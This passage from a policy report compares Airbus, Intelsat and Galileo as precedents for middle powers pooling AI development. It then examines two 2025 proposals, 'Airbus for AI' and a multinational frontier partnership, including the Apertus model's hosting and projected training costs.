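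Timing probably explains part of the disagreement with Baldwin and Krugman. They stopped at the A300, while Neven and Seabright wrote after the single-aisle A320 had become a success. Later econometric work estimated demand from the actual prices and sales of wide-bodied aircraft. It found that prices rose by about 3.7% after the United States and Europe agreed to limit subsidies in 1992, which suggests that airlines had been receiving part of the subsidy as lower prices.

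The price benefit to airlines is better established than the profit to taxpayers, since its direction is the same in both simulations. Some American critics think even lower prices do harm in the long run. ITIF (2018), a Washington think tank, says Boeing spent more than $15 billion and almost eight years on the 787 before it sold one, and argues that subsidised rivals leave Boeing less money for the next advance. That argument holds only if a more profitable Boeing would have spent the extra money on new aircraft, and a company without a close rival has less reason to do so.

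### The American reply

American officials and manufacturers complained about the subsidies from the late 1970s, when Airbus began to win a significant share of the market. In 1992 the United States and the European Community signed an agreement that limited direct government support, including Europe's launch aid, to 33% of the cost of developing a new aircraft. In exchange, the agreement limited indirect support, such as the benefits American manufacturers received from military and space research, to 3% of the industry's commercial turnover.

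The bargain lasted twelve years, until the United States withdrew in 2004 and each side brought a case against the other at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO found that both sides had given unlawful subsidies. It authorised American tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods in 2019 and European tariffs on $4 billion of American goods a year later, according to Air Freight News' *US and EU near deadline on $11.5 billion tariffs*. The duties fell on products such as wine, cheese and tobacco, Euronews (2026) reports, so people with no connection to aircraft bore much of the cost.

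In June 2021 the two sides suspended these tariffs for five years and agreed on principles for financing new aircraft (USTR, the American trade office, 2021). Either side could restore the tariffs if the other broke those principles, and Air Freight News' *U.S.-EU deal leaves doubts aircraft case will ever be resolved* questioned whether the dispute would ever end. Because Britain had left the EU, it had to negotiate its own truce to free Scotch whisky and biscuits from a 25% duty (Air Freight News, *US, U.K. reach Boeing-Airbus truce following EU agreement*).

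The truce was due to expire on 11 July 2026. On 7 July the European Commission extended its own suspension because Washington had not reimposed tariffs, according to MLex's *EU Commission prolongs pause on tariffs in Airbus-Boeing dispute* (2026). A news digest from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg carried a report that the two sides were still negotiating how long the new suspension would last. On 9 July President Trump also decided against new tariffs on aircraft and parts after a separate investigation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. holds off new tariffs on commercial aircraft imports* (2026). Travel Extra's *US Government imposes 180 day pause on aircraft import tariffs* (2026) reports that his proclamation allowed 180 days for talks, which would end in early January 2027.

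Airbus gave Europe bargaining strength but also a long dispute. Airlines everywhere could play two sellers against each other, and the United States negotiated limits on its own subsidies. That agreement came in 1992, 22 years after the consortium was founded, when Airbus was already a proven competitor. There is little sign that the plan for an aircraft, or the first 57 deliveries, won Europe any concession.

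Mutual dependence also limited the dispute. Europe and the United States are each other's largest market for aircraft components (*Gulf Times*, 2025). When new American tariffs threatened Airbus and Boeing in 2025, the two companies lobbied on the same side for months, and a provisional deal that July exempted aircraft and parts.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tan and colleagues see concentrated markets, very high costs of entry and military importance in both aircraft manufacturing and AI. They also identify differences, several of which affect whether a pooled AI laboratory could repeat what Airbus did.

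The biggest difference is speed. A successful airliner sells for about twenty years, so the A300 could win its first large customers five years after it entered service and still have most of its commercial life ahead. Tan and colleagues contrast this with AI developers that release new models every quarter. An AI model would be worthless after five years without customers. Launch aid would also be hard to copy, because a levy on use could not run for 21 years if users abandoned the model after one or two. A government would have to finance a succession of models and judge the laboratory by the whole series.

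Airbus also had time to catch up because the A300 faced no close competitor for its first eight years, while American firms competed with each other to sell larger aircraft. A pooled laboratory is unlikely to have that advantage in general-purpose AI, where several American and Chinese companies already compete for the same users. It might have it in a narrower field that the leaders neglect, though they could enter that field much faster than Boeing could design a competitor such as the 767.

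Learning by producing also works differently in AI. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, so developers don't learn to cut costs by making more copies. They learn by running experiments, training successive models and watching how people use them. This still favours an early leader with many users, but knowledge also spreads more easily than it did in aerospace. Tan and colleagues observe that nobody in 1965 could simply copy a Boeing 707, whereas a new AI developer can start from published model weights. That makes entry cheaper for all new developers, including a pooled laboratory.

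Airbus's dependence on American components looks similar at first to that of a pooled AI laboratory today. The A300 flew on General Electric engines, and the laboratory would run on American chips. In 1972 Washington tried to hold engine technology back by refusing General Electric a licence to share the core of a military engine with the French company Snecma. Presidents Nixon and Pompidou settled the dispute the following year, on terms that kept production of the core in the United States. The resulting engine, the CFM56, later powered many A320s.

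Rolls-Royce could build large jet engines, so a complete cut-off by the United States would have delayed Airbus and deprived American firms of a customer, but would not necessarily have ended the project. Middle powers have no such fallback for AI chips, and ASML gives Europe only limited leverage. A pooled laboratory would therefore depend on the leader's permission more than Airbus did, at least until its chips were installed.

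Airbus sold to a small number of expert customers who clearly stood to gain from a second supplier. Governments also owned or influenced many of Europe's airlines, which made early sales easier to arrange. AI developers serve hundreds of millions of people and many businesses, most of whom can already choose among several companies. Tan and colleagues reported in August 2025 that Mistral's chatbot had less than 4% of the market even in France. Buyers who want another supplier today mostly want one outside American and Chinese control. The June 2026 cut-off gave governments, banks and hospitals a stronger reason to want one, but these buyers are a narrower market than the airlines were for Airbus.

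Political pressure over where work is done would be at least as strong in a shared AI project as it was at Airbus. Airbus could satisfy several governments at once because a wing built in Britain fits a fuselage built in Germany. Dividing the work also caused problems. In 2006 engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse found that they had designed the A380's wiring with incompatible software, which helped to delay the aircraft by about two years. A large training run is harder to divide. Partners could share out data collection, testing and adaptation to national languages, but not the main data centre. Tan and colleagues want no permanent national quotas, although quotas of a sort held the Airbus partners together.

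Seabright was sceptical about copying Airbus long before anyone proposed it for AI. He argued that the model suits industries with high fixed costs, falling production costs and customers whose needs are easy to state, and that most kinds of software are different. Frontier AI has high fixed costs, but it also needs flexibility and openness to surprise, which he thought aerospace could do without.

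He also found no evidence that politicians choose projects worse than private investors do, but he thought they were much worse at ending projects that fail. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and ask for clear milestones and a planned shutdown if their company does not deliver. Because AI moves so fast, the deadline would have to come within a few years. Airbus would probably have failed such a test, since by the end of 1976 it had delivered only 26 aircraft and was struggling to find buyers for more.

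## Intelsat and Galileo: pooling when the leader already offers a shared system

Airbus competed with private companies, but in satellites the American government was already offering European states a system to share. In 1964 they joined Intelsat, the American-led organisation for satellite communications, bargained within it, and later built their own satellites and rockets. From 1998 they planned Galileo, their own satellite navigation system, although the American Global Positioning System (GPS) was free to use. Both cases are closer than Airbus to the choice between joining a leader's project and pooling. They show when the leader's terms changed, whether the European and American systems became rivals, and how much it cost to build a second system.

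### The bargain of 1964

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites. Congress had set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to run a commercial system. According to a February 1964 position paper, reprinted in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, the US government wanted to start soon, display American leadership, and have one worldwide system instead of several competing ones.

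The United States also had a commercial reason to include Europe. The paper called European participation desirable if the system was to be viable. A satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, and in most of Europe the state ran the telephone network, so the Europeans already controlled part of what the system needed. The paper said American bargaining power might be at its peak in the first years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and technology. It expected the Europeans to accept American management at first only in return for assurances about the permanent organisation.

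Comsat wanted to deal with European countries separately. On 5 March the State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, proposed bilateral talks. Ambassador Ortona replied for the European conference's 22 member governments that they were "determined to negotiate in common". On 23 March Chayes announced that an American delegation would meet them in April. The Europeans had secured joint talks in less than three weeks, even though they had no satellite and no working rocket.

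Governments opened the interim agreements for signature that August. The text, published in HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each founding member a share of the costs, ownership and votes. The shares were based on forecasts of each country's long-distance traffic.

| Founding members | Share of costs and votes |
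|---|---|
| Comsat, for the United States | 61% |
| European members together | 30.5% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5% |

Nothing could pass without Comsat, which could also win any ordinary vote by itself. Major decisions, such as budgets, charges and large contracts, needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the Europeans could block a major decision if they all voted together. But if members could not agree on the first global system's design, budget, contracts or launches within sixty days, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5, exactly what the three non-European members held. If those three backed Comsat, a united Europe could only delay these decisions by two months. Canada was already inclined to back Comsat. *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*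 (Slotten, 2015) cites Canadian cabinet minutes of August 1963 on the decision to support the American effort.

New members would reduce everyone's share, but the agreement limited newcomers to 17% in total, so Comsat's share could never fall below 50.6%. As manager, Comsat also prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and signed most contracts.

In return, the Europeans got a deadline for replacing the interim arrangements. The governing committee had to propose permanent ones by the start of 1969, and members were to aim to have them in force a year later. Members could also use inventions from Intelsat contracts royalty-free, but only for Intelsat's own satellites, and the rule excluded anything to do with rockets. When bids were equally good, the manager had to try to spread contracts in proportion to members' shares. This last rule achieved little. In 1971 the United States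 supplied 52% of Intelsat's capital but received 92% of its spending.

### What the permanent agreements changed

Negotiations on the permanent arrangements ran from 1969 to 1971, and the resulting agreement came into force on 12 February 1973. The text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreements, 1971 |
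|---|---|---|
| Basis of each member's share | Forecast traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
| Largest possible vote | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | 40% |
| What the United States needed to block a decision | Its own votes | Its own votes and usually three other governors |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own executive |
| Award of contracts | Spread by share when bids were equal | Best bid in an open international tender |

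The 40% limit alone would not have ended the American veto, because important decisions on the new board of governors needed two-thirds of the votes. The agreement therefore also let a proposal pass if all but three governors supported it, however few votes those governors held. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule Comsat and two allies. An assembly in which each state had one vote would consider broader policy.

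The change in management mattered as much as the change in voting. According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, the interim Intelsat was a consortium that could act only through one of its members, Comsat. The permanent Intelsat was a legal person that could own property and sign contracts itself. Comsat kept a management contract for six years, and a director general answerable to the board had to take office by the end of 1976.

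The final Intelsat agreement also allowed members to build regional satellite systems outside Intelsat, which the United States had at first opposed. States planning such a system first had to consult the other members about technical compatibility and "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The assembly could respond only with a recommendation, and Intelsat could not punish a state that ignored it.

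Europe had still not launched a communications satellite, so these concessions came before any pooled alternative existed. American records suggest that the prospect of one had some effect. In 1965 President Johnson had barred American help that would significantly encourage foreign communications satellites. By May 1966 Arnold Frutkin, NASA's head of international affairs, feared that Europe would turn its whole space effort to competing with the United States. The administration offered help with European rockets that summer and loosened Johnson's ban slightly in 1967. Edward Welsh, of the White House's space council, warned that Intelsat would break up if regional systems stayed outside it.

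The fear of European competition was only one of several causes. The interim agreements already provided for a renegotiation, and many of the 77 members by then had their own reasons to dislike an American majority. The American government also wanted a single system that everybody used, which required other countries to stay. Europe's influence in these talks came at least as much from the American need to keep it in Intelsat as from its plans to build something separate.

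### Symphonie and the decision to build Ariane

France and Germany had meanwhile combined two national projects into one experimental communications satellite, Symphonie. According to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program*, they counted on it to build skills that would win them a much larger share of Intelsat's contracts. Symphonie never became a commercial service, but the agency found evidence that this hope had come true "to at least some degree".

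It never did, because the partners had no rocket. They had planned to use Europa, a rocket that a group of European states was developing together, but the work was going badly. In 1968 they asked NASA to launch two satellites for a fee. NASA agreed on two conditions: that the two sides reached an understanding about Symphonie's experimental character, and that any later working system followed Intelsat's rules. Symphonie's directors took this as a refusal to launch a commercial satellite and kept to the European rocket, which looked more expensive and less certain.

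American promises on launches then changed with the politics in Washington. In October 1970 the State Department wrote that it would launch a European regional satellite unless Intelsat's members voted against it. The Europeans took this to mean that opponents would need a two-thirds majority. Four months later, after lobbying by Comsat and the American aerospace industry, a second letter said that the Europeans would need two-thirds in favour. If all 77 members voted, the Europeans would need 52 supporters, up from 26 under their reading of the first letter. The permanent agreement made Intelsat's findings on outside systems only recommendations, but the United States controlled the rockets and could treat those findings as binding when it decided what to launch.

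The Europa rocket failed on its last flight in November 1971, and the member states cancelled it in April 1973. France and Germany went back to NASA and accepted its terms in June 1974. NASA launched the two Symphonie satellites from Cape Canaveral in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts that the contract limited them to experimental and humanitarian use. Europeans had designed, built and paid for the satellites, but the United States could restrict their use because it supplied the rocket. A pooled AI laboratory could be in the same position if an American export licence for its chips limited what it could train or sell.

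In July 1973 the European governments agreed to build a new rocket, Ariane. André Lebeau, a former president of the French space agency, later argued that France could never have obtained this decision if the United States had sold the Symphonie launches without special conditions. Airbus' company history, *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*, also says that the "catch" in Symphonie shaped European space decisions for years. Both sources have a stake in the European programme. The American conditions helped the French case but don't fully explain the decision. France had wanted an independent rocket throughout, and the engineers now proposed a simple design based partly on an earlier French one.

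The other governments would support Ariane only in exchange for projects of their own. Germany wanted Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly in the American Space Shuttle, and Britain wanted a satellite for communications with ships. Both projects were included in the same package as Ariane. Britain had long doubted the case for a European rocket. Tony Benn, its technology minister in the 1960s, had objected to the idea that a project could be exempt from economic tests because it was European and international.

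### Whether the communications effort paid

Intelsat's membership terms improved before Europe had its own system, because the United States needed European telephone networks to make Intelsat work. The United States did not need European customers for its rockets, and the terms for launches got worse and stayed restrictive until Ariane offered a way around them. A credible plan for an alternative helped with Intelsat, where Europe already had something to withhold, but for launches Europe needed a working rocket.

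Intelsat helped make the European rocket Ariane viable. The engineer who proposed the company that sells Ariane launches recalls in Via Satellite that European government missions alone were too few to keep the rocket in production. An order from Intelsat in 1977, two years before Ariane's first flight, made his plan more credible. By 2007 Ariane had launched 38 Intelsat satellites, which made up more than 60% of the fleet then in service, according to an Arianespace launch kit. Intelsat, which Washington had created to prevent competing systems, had become one of Ariane's most valuable customers. Ariane competed hard with American rockets for this business, although the satellites worked alongside each other.

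The cost is harder to establish. European estimates in the 1960s put the price of the planned European rockets at about twice that of American ones. In 1971 the governments agreed to prefer European rockets only if they cost no more than 125% of the foreign price, but to pay whatever was necessary if the United States refused to launch. That rule is a rough measure of what independence was worth to them. The chief European negotiator thought that developing a rocket would cost about $1 billion, roughly what Washington was asking Europe to contribute to the Shuttle.

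Building a separate system was also slow. ESA's *First ESRO telecommunications studies* counts 16 years from the first proposal for a European regional satellite system to its first launch in 1983. Europe used Intelsat throughout that period. Membership gave it a service, some influence and a market while it built its own system, but also gave the United States a legal argument for restricting that system.

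### Why Europe wanted Galileo

Duplicating GPS was harder to justify because its civilian signal was already free worldwide and the system had no shared governing body on which Europe could win a seat. The American armed forces built and controlled GPS. Until May 2000 they deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and they could restrict it in a region during a war. European governments expected aircraft, ships, power networks and banks to depend on satellite positions and timing, and they wanted a system under civilian control. They also wanted European firms to have a larger share of the market for receivers and services.

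The EU decided to pursue Galileo in 1998, according to an American fact sheet that Times Higher Education republished as *U.S.-EU Summit*. American objections became public after Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers in December 2001 about the danger to military signals. In March 2002 the State Department said it saw no compelling need for Galileo because GPS would meet users' needs. European transport ministers released the money for development later that month.

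The military objection had a technical basis, because both systems would broadcast in the same narrow band of radio frequencies. The United States was introducing a new military signal, separated from the civilian one so that its forces could jam civilian GPS over a battlefield and still navigate. The EU planned an encrypted signal for its own police, emergency services and armed forces, and in early designs this signal overlapped the American military one. If an enemy gained access to the European signal, the United States could not jam it without also jamming its own military signal.

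### The 2004 agreement

Europe and the United States signed an agreement in Ireland on 26 June 2004. Europe changed the design of its encrypted signal so that it no longer overlapped with the American one. The fact sheet described the result as a guarantee that Galileo would not harm the ability of American and NATO forces to wage "navigation warfare". In exchange, the United States accepted a second system, including an encrypted service outside its control. The two sides also adopted a common design for the main civilian signal, so that a receiver could use both sets of satellites at little extra cost.

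They also agreed to consult before making any civilian system compulsory and not to discriminate in trade in satellite navigation, according to the Commerce Department's *GPS-Galileo Agreement*. The duty to consult mattered to American manufacturers because the EU could otherwise have required Galileo receivers in European aircraft or lorries. By accepting it, the EU gave up some freedom to create a captive market for its own system.

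Both sides claimed success. Loyola de Palacio, who signed for the Commission, said the agreement would let Galileo become the world standard for civilian use, according to the European Commission's *Galileo GPS Agreement* (2004). She was overselling it, since the agreement put the two systems on an equal footing. The agreement applied provisionally from November 2008, according to a European Commission proposal (2011), and entered into force in December 2011.

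When the two sides signed, Europe had committed money to Galileo but built very little, and no satellite had flown. Yet in a little over two years the United States had gone from denying any need for the system to agreeing on a shared signal. Europe's leverage came from the overlap between Galileo's planned signals and those of the American military. Once Washington believed that Europe would go ahead, it had a strong interest in deciding where the signals went, and the design was still easy to change. Europe would probably have won fewer concessions by threatening to build a system that didn't affect American forces.

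The effect on GPS is less certain. President Clinton ended the deliberate inaccuracy in May 2000, after the EU had decided to pursue Galileo, and in 2007 the United States said its next generation of satellites would not have this feature. Competition may have encouraged both decisions, but in 1996, before the EU had chosen to build anything, the United States had already set out to end the practice within ten years.

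### What the second navigation system cost

Galileo was meant to begin service in 2008. Initial services started in December 2016, with 18 satellites in orbit and the constellation incomplete, and a free high-accuracy service followed in January 2023. Under the original plan, private companies would have paid two-thirds of the deployment cost. Talks with them collapsed in 2007, partly because they did not expect enough revenue to cover their risks. The American government already provided GPS for free, which made it hard to charge for a navigation signal.

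Taxpayers therefore paid for the whole deployment. EU budgets set aside €3.4 billion for 2007–2013 and €7.1 billion for 2014–2020, though these sums also cover EGNOS, a smaller system that makes GPS more accurate over Europe. They exclude earlier development and all spending since 2020. The money bought European control and gave users two systems in case one failed. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers fell back on GPS.

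A pooled AI laboratory could have the same trouble earning revenue, since it would compete with free open-weight models. Governments might have to pay for control and security of supply without expecting sales to cover the cost.

### Limits of the satellite comparison

New satellite systems did little harm to the existing ones. More navigation satellites give every user more accurate positions, and demand for communications grew fast enough for Intelsat and regional systems to expand together. The United States could accept Galileo and the regional systems once it had protected its military signals and its companies' access to the market. A pooled frontier model, by contrast, would compete directly for the leader's customers, and there would be no technical fix as simple as moving a signal to another part of the radio band.

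The Europeans' bargaining assets don't carry over easily to AI either. Intelsat could not connect a call to France without French cooperation, but an American company can train and sell an AI model without the cooperation of any given middle power. The closest equivalent is control of a chokepoint, such as ASML's machines, and only a few countries have that.

Delay also matters less for satellites than it would for AI. Galaxy 17, one of the Intelsat satellites launched on Ariane, had a design life of 15 years, so a system that arrived a decade late could still be useful for a long time. Ariane first flew six years after governments agreed to build it, soon enough for them to escape American launch conditions. A pooled AI laboratory that waited six years for a substitute for American chips would fall several generations of models behind.

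## Two proposals of 2025: a public AI company and a multinational frontier partnership

In 2025, two groups of researchers used these precedents to argue for pooled AI projects. "Airbus for AI" (Tan and colleagues, August) proposes an international company that would sell AI products under public control. The Blueprint (Abecassis and colleagues, 24 November) proposes that governments build frontier models together. Both groups admire Airbus. Tan and colleagues also cite Galileo as a warning about tight budgets and quarrels between member states, and Abecassis and colleagues list Intelsat among the collaborations worth learning from.

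### How the public AI company would work

Tan and colleagues think that middle powers already spend enough public money on AI to make pooling it worthwhile. Several governments have paid national laboratories to train language models, such as Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Spain's Salamandra, but few people use them. The laboratories have powerful computers but no risk capital and little experience of developing products. A $30 million model or a $500 million data centre is too small to challenge the leaders. If governments support a private company instead, a foreign firm may buy it. In 2024 the American chip maker AMD bought Silo, a Finnish AI company that had used public supercomputers.

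Tan and colleagues propose joining up the efforts that governments already fund. Each country would choose at least one national entity, which could be a company such as Mistral or Cohere, a public laboratory such as Japan's RIKEN, or a new partnership between a company and a laboratory. Each entity would need support at the top of government and frontier-level skill in at least one part of AI development. They name ten candidate countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain.

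The shared company would handle pre-training once for all members. This is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge quantity of text. The company would also pool computers and experts, and sell the models under one brand through one API, the interface that lets other software send requests to a model. Each national entity would do its own post-training, the cheaper second stage, which adapts the model to particular tasks and users. It would add local languages and data at this stage, then run the adapted model in domestic data centres.

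Tan and colleagues compare the national entities to flag carriers, the national airlines that buy aircraft from Airbus and fly them under their own names. A Japanese AI company would own its Japanese model much as Japan Airlines owns its planes. Airbus divided its work by component, but dividing it by stage suits AI better because one pre-trained model can support any number of adaptations. Dividing by stage could, however, put members in competition with the company they own. A Spanish bank might buy from the shared API or from the Spanish flag carrier, and Tan and colleagues leave open who would get the revenue.

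Sharing the first stage should save money. In a column in the Taipei Times, Tan and Jacob Taylor, a fellow at Brookings, claim that participants could move up to 70% of their pre-training funds to other work. They don't show the calculation, but simple arithmetic makes the figure plausible. A small group, however, would have to choose between saving that much and building a much larger model. Suppose four laboratories each planned to spend 100 units on pre-training. If each moves 70 units elsewhere, the four have 120 left for the shared model, only slightly more than one of them would have spent alone. Ten laboratories would have 300.

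Several rules are meant to stop politics from slowing the company down. It should start with four laboratories instead of twenty, and its managers should base commercial decisions on customers' needs. As the comparison with Airbus showed, Tan and colleagues also reject permanent national quotas and want a planned shutdown if the company fails. They leave open its legal form, which could be a merger, a cooperative like the early Visa card network, or a looser federation. The rule against quotas may be the hardest to keep, because a finance minister can more easily defend the spending if some of the work is guaranteed to be done at home.

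Governments could also create demand by promising to buy a product before it exists. Brookings recommends a stronger version, in which middle powers bind themselves to opening public contracts to each other's suppliers. That would give a new developer its first large customers and revenue it could borrow against.

Tan and colleagues would also let each member country run its flag carrier as a public utility. Regulators usually let a utility recover the cost of its equipment over the equipment's life, plus a fixed return on the part not yet recovered. Because AI chips don't last for decades as power lines do, Tan and colleagues suggest a recovery period of two or three years.

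Suppose a flag carrier buys €900 million of chips, and its regulator lets it recover the cost over three years and earn a 6% return. In the first year it may collect €354 million from customers, of which €300 million is for the chips and €54 million is the return. For a €900 million pipeline with a 30-year life, the first-year charge would be only €84 million. Customers of a water company have to pay such charges because they have no other supplier, but AI users could switch to a free open-weight model, leaving taxpayers to cover the shortfall.

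### The first step and the hosting of Apertus

The proposed first step is a small trial in which ten people would work for three months with about 100,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Tan and colleagues estimate that the computing time would cost about $150,000. That is probably less than the ten salaries. They suggest that two laboratories would be enough for the trial, although elsewhere they advise starting with four.

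That much compute would run 46 chips for three months, far too little to train a competitive model. Apertus, a Swiss language model, took 6 million GPU-hours for its final training run alone, according to Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*. The trial would offer people existing open models and test whether the laboratories can work together and whether anyone wants the product.

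Something close to this trial happened almost at once. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus on 2 September 2025. They published its weights, training data and code, and anyone may use it commercially. Supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public day and night, so Public AI, a non-profit project that Tan helps to run, opened a service called the Inference Utility on the same day. (Inference means running a finished model.)

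Partners in several countries lend the service their computers. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), load-balancing software sends each request to a suitable cluster in any of these countries, and the user sees a single website or API. Switzerland and Singapore each have their own standing instructions for the model and an experimental store of national reference material. In this respect the service is a small working version of the flag-carrier idea.

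Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) reports a first-month allocation of more than 115,000 GPU-hours, on 20 clusters in at least five countries. That is enough to keep 160 chips running around the clock for the month, and more than Tan and colleagues budgeted for their entire three-month trial. The partners included the Swiss centre, Australia's National Computational Infrastructure, AI Singapore, the cloud company Exoscale and Amazon Web Services (AWS). Public AI counted more than 15,000 users in the first week. Jourdan, Bailón Humpert and colleagues report in *How Public AI delivers sovereign LLM inference on AWS and Intel* that the service had thousands of users a day by June 2026. They work for Amazon, Intel and Public AI, so they have a stake in the service's success.

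The partners pooled the running of a model, where sharing saves least. This gave them some flexibility, because public demand rises and falls sharply and a group of clusters can absorb a peak that would overwhelm one of them. But the hosting did not test shared pre-training, the source of most of the expected savings, or customers' willingness to pay. In February 2026 the service was still free to the public because partners donated the compute, and Public AI was considering advertising and paid subscriptions.

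The service also relied heavily on an American company. Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026) describes three groups of eight chips at Amazon's Zurich site, for which Amazon provided about $124,000 in credits over three months. The data stayed under Swiss jurisdiction, but Amazon must obey orders from Washington. The service was still less exposed than Anthropic's foreign customers were in June 2026, because it sent many requests to Exoscale and to the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany, and anyone could download the weights. An American order to Amazon would have reduced the service's capacity without taking the model away.

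Apertus is much weaker than the leading models. The first version scored 69.6% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored above 92%. Sanders and Schneier judge Apertus closer to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. Apertus was also cheap, with a computing cost they estimate at $36–100 million, assuming commercial prices of $6–10 per GPU-hour. At the $1.50 per GPU-hour that Tan and colleagues assume for their trial, the final run would have cost $9 million, though the two prices may refer to different chips.

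A year after the release, users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but weaknesses on key tasks still limited its competitiveness, according to *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, also handles images and sound. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* reports that the next version is in training and due in 2027, and that more than ten providers now offer Apertus. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, told a conference that Switzerland develops its own AI because access to foreign models is not guaranteed. Blick calls the June cut-off the best-known example.

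A plan in Singapore comes closest to shared pre-training. SEA-LION, the country's family of models for South-East Asian languages, had come to rely on adapting models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. Sanders and Schneier reported in February 2026 that a coming release would use Apertus instead. Swiss taxpayers would then have paid for the pre-training, and Singapore only for the adaptation. Tan and colleagues want the same division of work, but they also want countries to share the cost of pre-training, which Singapore would not have done.

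The company does not appear to exist yet. In September 2025, Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* described its team as "actively incubating the idea". A year later, builders of open-source models held a summit, which the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site lists as "Blueprints for Global Collaboration". Tan told Sanders and Schneier that he thinks most countries have neither the capacity nor the interest to build a large model with their own resources. A shared model would help with capacity, but governments with little interest in a national model may not want to pay for an international one.

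### The Blueprint's case for a frontier partnership

Abecassis and colleagues begin with a dilemma. A country that adopts American or Chinese AI becomes dependent on the leader, which could copy sensitive data, restrict or end the service, and demand trade concessions. The leader's values would also shape every application built on its models. A country that holds back risks weakness, because the leaders may use AI to pull ahead in industry, science and war, and the gap could grow quickly if AI speeds up the development of better AI.

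The cut-off of June 2026, seven months later, showed that the danger of losing access was real. But countries have more choices than dependence or abstention. A hospital can use an American model every day and keep an open-weight one ready in case it loses access. The backup would be less capable, but keeping it costs far less than building a frontier laboratory. The dilemma is hardest to avoid where a weaker model would be useless, as it might be in cyber-defence.

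Abecassis and colleagues compare four strategies, and conclude that only a multinational partnership is both competitive and independent at a bearable cost.

| Strategy | Competitive with the frontier? | Protects sovereignty? | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import closed models | Yes, but months late, and the seller can restrict access | No | Cheap at first, with lasting dependence |
| Adopt open models | No, more than six months behind | Partly | Cheap |
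| Back national companies | Behind, because efforts are fragmented | Partly, and they may need foreign owners | Expensive for each country |
| Form a multinational partnership | Achievable | Yes, through joint control and guaranteed access | Members share the cost |

Abecassis and colleagues adapted this table from one by Tan and colleagues, who also rated national laboratories and research consortia and judged both uncompetitive. Tan and colleagues gave proposals for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, as an example of a consortium with the wrong incentives for making products and too little access to capital. Abecassis and colleagues left out both rows and added one for their own partnership, for which they cite CERN as a precedent. Their partnership might avoid the faults that Tan and colleagues saw, but in the table they simply assume that it does.

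The partnership would pool compute, researchers and data. For compute, Abecassis and colleagues point to JUPITER, a German supercomputer with 24,000 AI chips, and to a French machine planned for 2026. They also count on five European gigafactories, which are very large AI data centres, and expected each to have more than 100,000 chips by 2027. Together the gigafactories would have at least twenty times as many chips as JUPITER, so the case for sufficient compute rested mostly on data centres that did not yet exist. A joint project would also have to compete with companies and universities for time on them.

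Data is a smaller part of the argument. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that developers can find most training text on the public internet. The expensive data is material that experts have written or labelled, such as worked answers to medical questions. Members could share the cost of producing it and add data from their own industries. Data is probably the easiest resource to start pooling, because the work needs no large machine and members can divide it by language or profession.

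The partnership would have a few core sites, fewer than it has member states, because strong research groups need many good people in one place. Other members could contribute money, data or computing time. Some training could also take place across borders. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a summary of the Blueprint on the OECD's AI website, cites work by the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each centre trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a coordinator. The coordinator combines the changes and sends out a new copy, and the cycle repeats, so the data never leave the country. The work with Bristol is research into the method and provides little evidence on whether it would work for a frontier model.

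Member states would oversee the project, and an appointed management would run it with enough freedom to make decisions quickly. Abecassis and colleagues leave most of the difficult terms to the founders, including how much each country would pay and where the core sites would be. They also leave open whether members would license the finished model, use it through a central service, or release it to everyone. Intelsat's founders had to settle costs and votes before they could begin, and those terms determined how much influence Europe had.

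### What the frontier would cost

Abecassis and colleagues use past trends to project the costs of the leading training run and the largest computing cluster. For the training run, they start with the roughly $480 million spent on xAI's Grok 4, the leading run of 2025, and multiply by 2.4 each year. Three years of growth give $0.48 billion × 2.4³ = $6.6 billion in 2028. For the cluster, they start with the $3 billion price of the hardware behind the earlier Grok 3 and multiply by 1.9 each year, which gives $3 billion × 1.9³ = $20.6 billion after three years.

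| Year | Leading training run | Leading cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.48 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 2026 | $1.15 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.76 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.64 billion | $20.6 billion |

The arithmetic is right, but adding the two columns together would count some of the chips twice, because the cost of a training run already includes a share of the hardware cost, spread over the hardware's working life. A laboratory that owned its cluster would pay the larger amount upfront, while one that rented would pay closer to the smaller amount for each run, plus the owner's profit.

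Small changes in the growth rate greatly change the projected cost. If the cost of training tripled every year, the 2028 run would cost $13 billion, almost twice the projection. In a note, Abecassis and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times their own figure for that year.

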